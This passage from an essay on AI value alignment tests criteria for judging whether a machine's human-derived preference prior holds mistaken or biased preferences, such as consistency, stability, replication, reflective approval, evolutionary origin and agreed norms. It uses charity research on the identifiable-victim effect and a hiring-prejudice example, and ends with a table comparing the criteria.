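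Many AI researchers use a stronger standard of consistency, expected utility theory, which requires people to choose whatever has the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that rational people have to meet this standard. One of its requirements is completeness, meaning that a person can rank any two options or call them equally good. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has defended completeness with another money pump. In it, a woman who can't rank nursing against music has an offer of a nursing job with a bonus. She swaps it for a job in an orchestra, then swaps that for the same nursing job without the bonus. Neither swap went against her preferences, but she has lost the bonus.

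Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Elliott Thornley's reply that the woman can protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the nursing job with the bonus, she refuses the same job without it. She can then leave nursing and music unranked without anyone exploiting her. This reply convincingly defends incomplete preferences, but it doesn't help the stamp collector, whose preferences are circular.

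Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have two further doubts. Working out perfectly consistent choices can take more computation than any person or machine has. And expected utility theory constrains how someone's preferences fit together but not which ones are acceptable, so it gives no guidance on questions such as how to value human and animal lives.

The case of Rokia is such a question. Each participant read only one letter, so nobody contradicted themselves. Someone who always gives more to identified victims has transitive preferences. Small and colleagues call the pattern a bias because people care inconsistently about lives, but this assumes that lives count equally, a principle they take from utilitarianism. Even with that principle, consistency doesn't determine whether $2.83 was too much or $1.17 too little, and they write that "there is no 'correct' value of a life".

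### Stability across frames

Joe's choice between cake and fruit depends on which is at the front of the counter. Thoma defends Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's rule for such cases. An economist records each choice and its circumstances, such as the display, and discards clear mistakes. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If Joe takes cake on some days and fruit on others, neither counts as better for him. But if he never takes stale bread when he could have cake or fruit, both count as better for him than the bread.

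This rule hardly overrules anyone, since it uses only people's own choices. Robert Sugden, one of Infante's coauthors, has asked why a measure of welfare should ignore context if people's choices don't. Thoma answers that people have desires about particular features of their options, such as taste and health, and combine them only when they have to choose. If someone always chooses the same way, the combined desires clearly favour one option. If the choice varies, the desires may be too vague to settle it, and the economist should leave it unsettled to avoid the false precision of *preference purification*.

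However, the rule often gives no ranking, and it works poorly when people make random errors. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, people choose an option that is better by one unit 73% of the time, so the chance of choosing it ten times in a row is only about 4%. After ten choices, the rule would almost always leave the two options unranked. Further choices can remove rankings but never restore them, so a machine could rank fewer options as it observed more choices. A designer could treat rare reversals as slips, but would then have to decide how rare they must be.

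The stability test also uses the same kind of data as a prior taken from choices, and a prejudice that appears under every condition passes it. If the manager marks down foreign names whether she is tired or rested, her preference counts as unambiguous under the rule.

The preference for one child looks much less stable. In another experiment by Small and colleagues, people gave $2.38 after reading about Rokia, $1.14 after reading the statistics, and $1.43 after reading both. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, found that a single victim's advantage depended on whether people considered the victim and a group separately or together. Mood seems to matter too. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people in a negative mood gave more to identified victims, but people in a positive mood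 did not.

These experiments mostly compared different people, so they don't prove that any one donor would switch. If a donor does switch, Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't rank Rokia against the others, and a machine with money to distribute would have to decide some other way.

Doctors face a similar conflict between frames. *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity* describes research by Redelmeier and Tversky, in which physicians were more likely to recommend extra low-cost tests and in-person visits for an individual patient than as a policy for patients in general. It isn't obvious which frame is distorted, because doctors may notice needs that a policy overlooks when they think about one patient, and costs to other patients when they think about policy.

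### Replication and agreement

A designer should check that people have a preference before asking whether it is mistaken. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, propose replicating the key findings about human values before anyone builds them into a machine. Large replication projects had found that many published results in psychology and other sciences did not hold up. They would begin with "linchpin" results, whose confirmation would increase confidence in a whole field. Researchers would suggest candidates on an open platform and debate them until they agreed which to repeat. One starting point the paper suggests is the research behind rival theories of emotion. Repeating that research would test the basis of Sarma and Hay's own list of mammalian values.

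The identifiable victim effect shows why replication should be checked first. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, records one attempt to repeat the work of Small and colleagues, in which Maier and colleagues found no effect. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated a related experiment by Kogut and Ritov, this time with 2,003 Americans. Participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names and pictures, and neither difference had a reliable effect on how much they were willing to give.

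An earlier meta-analysis of 41 effects found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying victims and helping them, which accounts for a quarter of one percent of the variation in how much people help. When Maier and colleagues corrected it for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate fell to 0.002.

Results also vary with the method used. In most of the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a child increased the emotion people reported but not the amount they were willing to give. A prior based on feelings would therefore include a preference for identified children that a prior based on donations would omit. In *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making*, where participants allocated vaccines, identifying a single person had no effect or a negative one in two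 of the three experiments, while identifying a group had a more reliably positive effect. This is nearly the reverse of what Kogut and Ritov found.

Some people may still favour identified victims. *The elusive power of the individual victim*, which reports another failure to find the effect, suggests that it may depend on the wording of the appeal or on how analytically people think. But a machine shouldn't assume that the preference is widespread. Assuming that it is a widespread *bias* could also do harm. A machine that expected photographs to sway donors would discount what they gave to Rokia, even if they cared about her for good reasons.

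Replication uses new data, so it can expose a fluke or a badly designed study, but the new participants may share the old ones' errors. If managers in twenty countries rate job applicants lower for having foreign names, repeating the study confirms that the prejudice is common but gives no reason to keep it in the prior. If managers in one country don't, the others may be prejudiced, or the study's names may have suggested something different there. Replication can therefore show that people lack a preference attributed to them, but not that a preference they do have is wrong.

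### Approval after information and reflection

Richard Brandt, the critic of *reflective equilibrium*, proposed a different test, meant to use facts and logic without relying on anyone's moral intuitions. It counts a desire as rational if the desire would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. For example, the manager's distrust of foreign applicants might fade if she kept being reminded how well foreign employees had done. If it didn't fade, the test would count it as rational.

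The approval a person would give with full information has a strong claim to authority because it is their own. But full information can change people so much that their new desires no longer apply to their old situation. Thoma imagines having all publicly available information and so no longer wanting to read or learn. That wouldn't show that someone who is still ignorant has no interest in learning. A common fix is to ask what the informed person would want for their uninformed self, but this requires another judgement about how to advise someone in a different position.

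Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar idea to all of humanity, and also imagines that people had grown up further together. The machine would act where their extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. This could remove many prejudices that rest on ignorance, and it doesn't lock in today's opinions.

Checking a prior against what humanity would want after long reflection has a serious flaw. Nobody can observe what people would want then, so the machine would have to predict it from a model of people. That model would have to start from something like a human-derived prior, along with assumptions about which changes count as learning and which as corruption. If the prior wrongly treated distrust of outsiders as one of people's deepest values, the machine might predict that people would keep it on reflection, and the prediction would agree with the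 prior because it was derived from it.

Small and colleagues ran something like a miniature version of Brandt's test. Before reading their letter, half the participants in the first experiment read a short explanation that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics:

| | Average gift after reading about Rokia | Average gift after reading the statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | $2.83 | $1.17 |
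| With the explanation | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The explanation nearly eliminated the gap, but only because people gave less to Rokia; they didn't give significantly more in response to the statistics. In a second experiment, it made no difference whether the explanation described people as giving more to specific victims or less to statistical ones, so participants probably weren't just following a hint about which amount was wrong. If informed choices are authoritative, then the special concern for Rokia was a mistake, and so was much of the generosity.

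A supporter of Brandt could reply that one paragraph about research isn't vivid exposure to the facts. Donors who had met each of the millions of hungry people might have given more to all of them. No experiment can test this, but Small and colleagues found that the way people were thinking affected how much they gave. Participants who first did some arithmetic gave less to Rokia than those who first described their feelings about words such as "baby", though both groups had the same facts about her. A designer would have to decide which group's donations better reflected its values.

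Reflection can also make people disagree more. Small and colleagues cite a study by Skitka and colleagues in which people decided whether to subsidise treatment for patients with AIDS, some of whom seemed responsible for their illness. When distracted, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to the patients they blamed. When they had time to think, the liberals helped all the patients equally, while the conservatives still gave less help to those they blamed.

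### Where a judgement came from

A judgement's history can be a reason to distrust it. The philosopher Sharon Street made the best-known evolutionary argument of this kind. People value their children's survival, and an obvious explanation is that ancestors who did so left more descendants. Suppose there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. If natural selection had nothing to do with those truths, it would have led people to them only by a remarkable coincidence. Selection might instead have favoured people who could detect moral truths, but this explains human values less well than the simpler idea that these values helped people reproduce.

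The claim is that people would have the same moral intuition whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, as with Roxanne's fuel gauge, so the fact that people have the intuition is not evidence for or against it.

Street's argument applies to all seven emotional systems that Sarma and Hay would build into a prior, to care as much as to rage, so it can't be used to separate good values from bad ones. Street concludes that there are no moral truths independent of what creatures value. If she is right, there are no such truths for a prior to miss, and its evolutionary origin is no objection to it.

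Singer and Joshua Greene use the origins of intuitions more selectively, to discredit some and keep others. Greene has suggested that people feel a strong duty to someone in danger nearby, and little duty to distant strangers, because their ancestors could help only those nearby. A picture of Rokia may set off a response that evolved for a child within reach. If distance and photographs make no moral difference, a designer should discount the extra $1.66 that Rokia received.

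Critics, including the philosopher Guy Kahane, reply that such arguments also count against beliefs their proponents want to keep. The sympathy that moved donors to help Rokia has the same evolutionary history as their indifference to the statistics. So does the conviction that pain is bad, on which Singer's utilitarianism relies. Discounting everything with an evolutionary explanation might leave no reason to give money to anyone. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek answer that equal concern for strangers is an exception, because it would not have helped anyone's ancestors reproduce. That may be true, but culture and upbringing can also spread mistaken beliefs, so a belief that evolution doesn't explain could still be wrong.

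The criterion draws on evidence outside the prior, such as evolutionary biology and brain research, but that evidence shows only what caused a response. To argue that the cause is a bad guide to value, Greene and Singer also need the judgement that distance doesn't matter morally. Someone who shares that judgement already has a reason to discount the response without knowing what caused it.

### Moral principles and agreed norms

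A prejudice can be consistent, stable, widespread and free of factual error, and it can survive reflection. To reject it anyway, a designer needs a moral principle, such as the rule of equal treatment that the manager breaks.

The manager's preferences may be a good guide to her own welfare, but that doesn't entitle her to impose them on applicants. Principles like this one limit what people may do to each other, so they can overrule a preference without denying that the person really has it. However, principles also come from human judgement, which makes it hard to use them as an independent check. A designer who picks one is relying on a judgement that somebody else may reject.

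Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake in an AI system should negotiate and agree on standards suited to its social role, rather than leaving the choice to a single designer. A hiring system would follow norms for hiring, and a personal assistant would follow norms for assistants. This differs from averaging people's preferences, because people can accept a rule that goes against what they would like in a particular case. The manager might want her nephew to get the job and still agree that a hiring system shouldn't favour relatives.

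Agreement is also the only one of these criteria that gives a say to people the prior may have left out. If the prior came from managers, the applicants are a partly independent check on it, since they are unlikely to share a prejudice against themselves. The check is weaker if they have little bargaining power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's point that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Applicants who have come to expect unfair treatment may settle for a slightly less unfair rule. Young children, animals and future people can't negotiate at all, so someone else has to negotiate for them.

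In the case of Rokia, whether it is acceptable to favor one identified child depends on who is spending the money. Most people would probably agree that donors may spend their own $5 as they like, but few would let a public agency give one child priority because her photograph appeared in a newspaper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand children are in equal danger, and that an agency can spend its whole budget on saving whichever child gets into the news or use the same money to save five others. Before anyone knows who will be in the news, every child has reason to prefer the second policy, because it gives each of them a 5 in 1,000 chance of rescue instead of 1 in 1,000.

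The same children might still want the charity to use photographs. Small and colleagues suggest that people might give much less overall if appeals never identified a victim. At the averages from their first experiment, a thousand donors would give $2,830 after reading about Rokia and $1,170 after reading the statistics. The children would be better off if the charity showed Rokia's picture and divided the larger sum among them all. But the letter told donors that their money would go to Rokia, and they could reasonably object to a rule that let charities mislead them. An acceptable appeal would therefore have to say that she stood for many others.

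### Comparing the answers

A designer can't settle the case of Rokia by counting verdicts, because several of the criteria test different things. Replication tests whether people have the preference, approval after reflection tests whether they would keep it, and agreed norms determine when anyone may act on it. The order of the criteria also matters, because if the effect isn't real, there is no widespread preference to correct, and the other verdicts apply only to the donors who do have it.

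| Criterion | Does it rest on the same data as the prior? | Can it tell good priors from bad? | Why should it overrule people? | Verdict on favouring the one child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | No | Yes, but only on matters of fact, logic and probability | False beliefs frustrate people's own aims | No error unless the donor has the facts wrong |
| Consistency | Partly: a logical rule applied to the same choices | Rarely: consistent prejudices pass | Circular preferences can cost people money | Consistent, unless all lives must count equally |
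| Stability across frames | Usually | Partly: stable prejudices pass | It mostly defers to people's own choices | No ranking if the donor's choice varies |
| Replication and agreement | New data, but often the same errors | It exposes false findings, not shared prejudices | It overrules claims about people, not their preferences | Probably not a widespread preference |
| Approval after reflection | Partly: the same people, or a model of them | Partly: prejudices that survive reflection pass | The verdict is the person's own | Largely disappeared in one experiment, along with much of the giving |
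| Origin | Partly: it adds evidence about causes | Not without a further moral judgement | A response with an unreliable cause lends a belief no support | Discount it, though sympathy has the same origin |
| Principles and agreed norms | Partly: human judgement, but possibly other people's | Yes, if the principle or agreement is sound | Preferences don't entitle people to wrong others | Acceptable for a private donor, not for a public agency |
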